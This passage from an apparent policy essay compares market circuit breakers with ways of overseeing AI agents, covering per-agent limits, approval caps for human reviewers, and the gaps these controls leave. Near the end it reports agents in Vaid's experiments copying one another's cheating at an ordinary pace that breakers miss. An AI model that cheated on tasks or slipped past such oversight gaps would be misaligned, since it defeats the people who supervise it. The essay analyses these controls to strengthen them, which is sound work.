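The kill function also cancels orders that have not yet led to a trade. Stopping an AI agent often doesn't offer the same protection, because the agent may already have sent the email or deleted the file. To get that protection, a company would have to delay the agent's important actions. Reid and colleagues suggest such a waiting period for transactions between agents, so that the people responsible have time to cancel.

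### Limits on each agent

The small parts of market regulation transfer best to AI oversight. A company can limit each agent with simple rules that run outside the model, like the fast path and hard limits that worked in Wang and Saxena's simulation. It can also make the agent's actions easy to undo.

Robinhood already applies a limit of this kind. A customer's AI agent can place trades only in a separate account, according to LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026). If the customer puts $500 in that account and doesn't let the agent borrow, the agent can lose at most $500. However, the agent can see the balances, account numbers and order history of all the customer's accounts, and the trading limit doesn't stop it from leaking that information.

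Companies can also measure some signs of trouble inside their own systems, even though no public signal exists. Reid and colleagues suggest capping the number of approvals per human reviewer. If agents exceed the cap, the system slows down, pauses less important agents or brings in more reviewers. Suppose each of five reviewers can properly check 30 actions an hour. Once agents request more than 150 approvals an hour, reviewers will start to approve actions without reading them. Companies can calculate this threshold from how long a careful check takes, without having to guess what level of activity is dangerous.

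False halts also do less harm when they are small. If a limit wrongly stops one agent, one customer has to wait, and a person can restart the agent without consulting other companies. An attacker who triggers the limit on purpose gains little unless the agent was guarding something important.

The main weakness of individual limits is that many small actions can add up. If each agent may send 20 emails an hour, 10,000 agents can still send 200,000. Capping the number of agents helps, but only within one organisation. The agents that crashed Wang and Saxena's simulated market held just 300 shares each. Limits on each agent can reduce this risk if most operators adopt them, but an operator that does so may lose business to competitors while others get much of the benefit. Rule 15c3-5 deals with this by binding every broker.

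Breakers of any size also miss misbehaviour that happens at an ordinary pace. For example, the agents that copied one another's cheating in Vaid's experiments submitted code as usual, without sending unusual numbers of messages or using up a shared resource.
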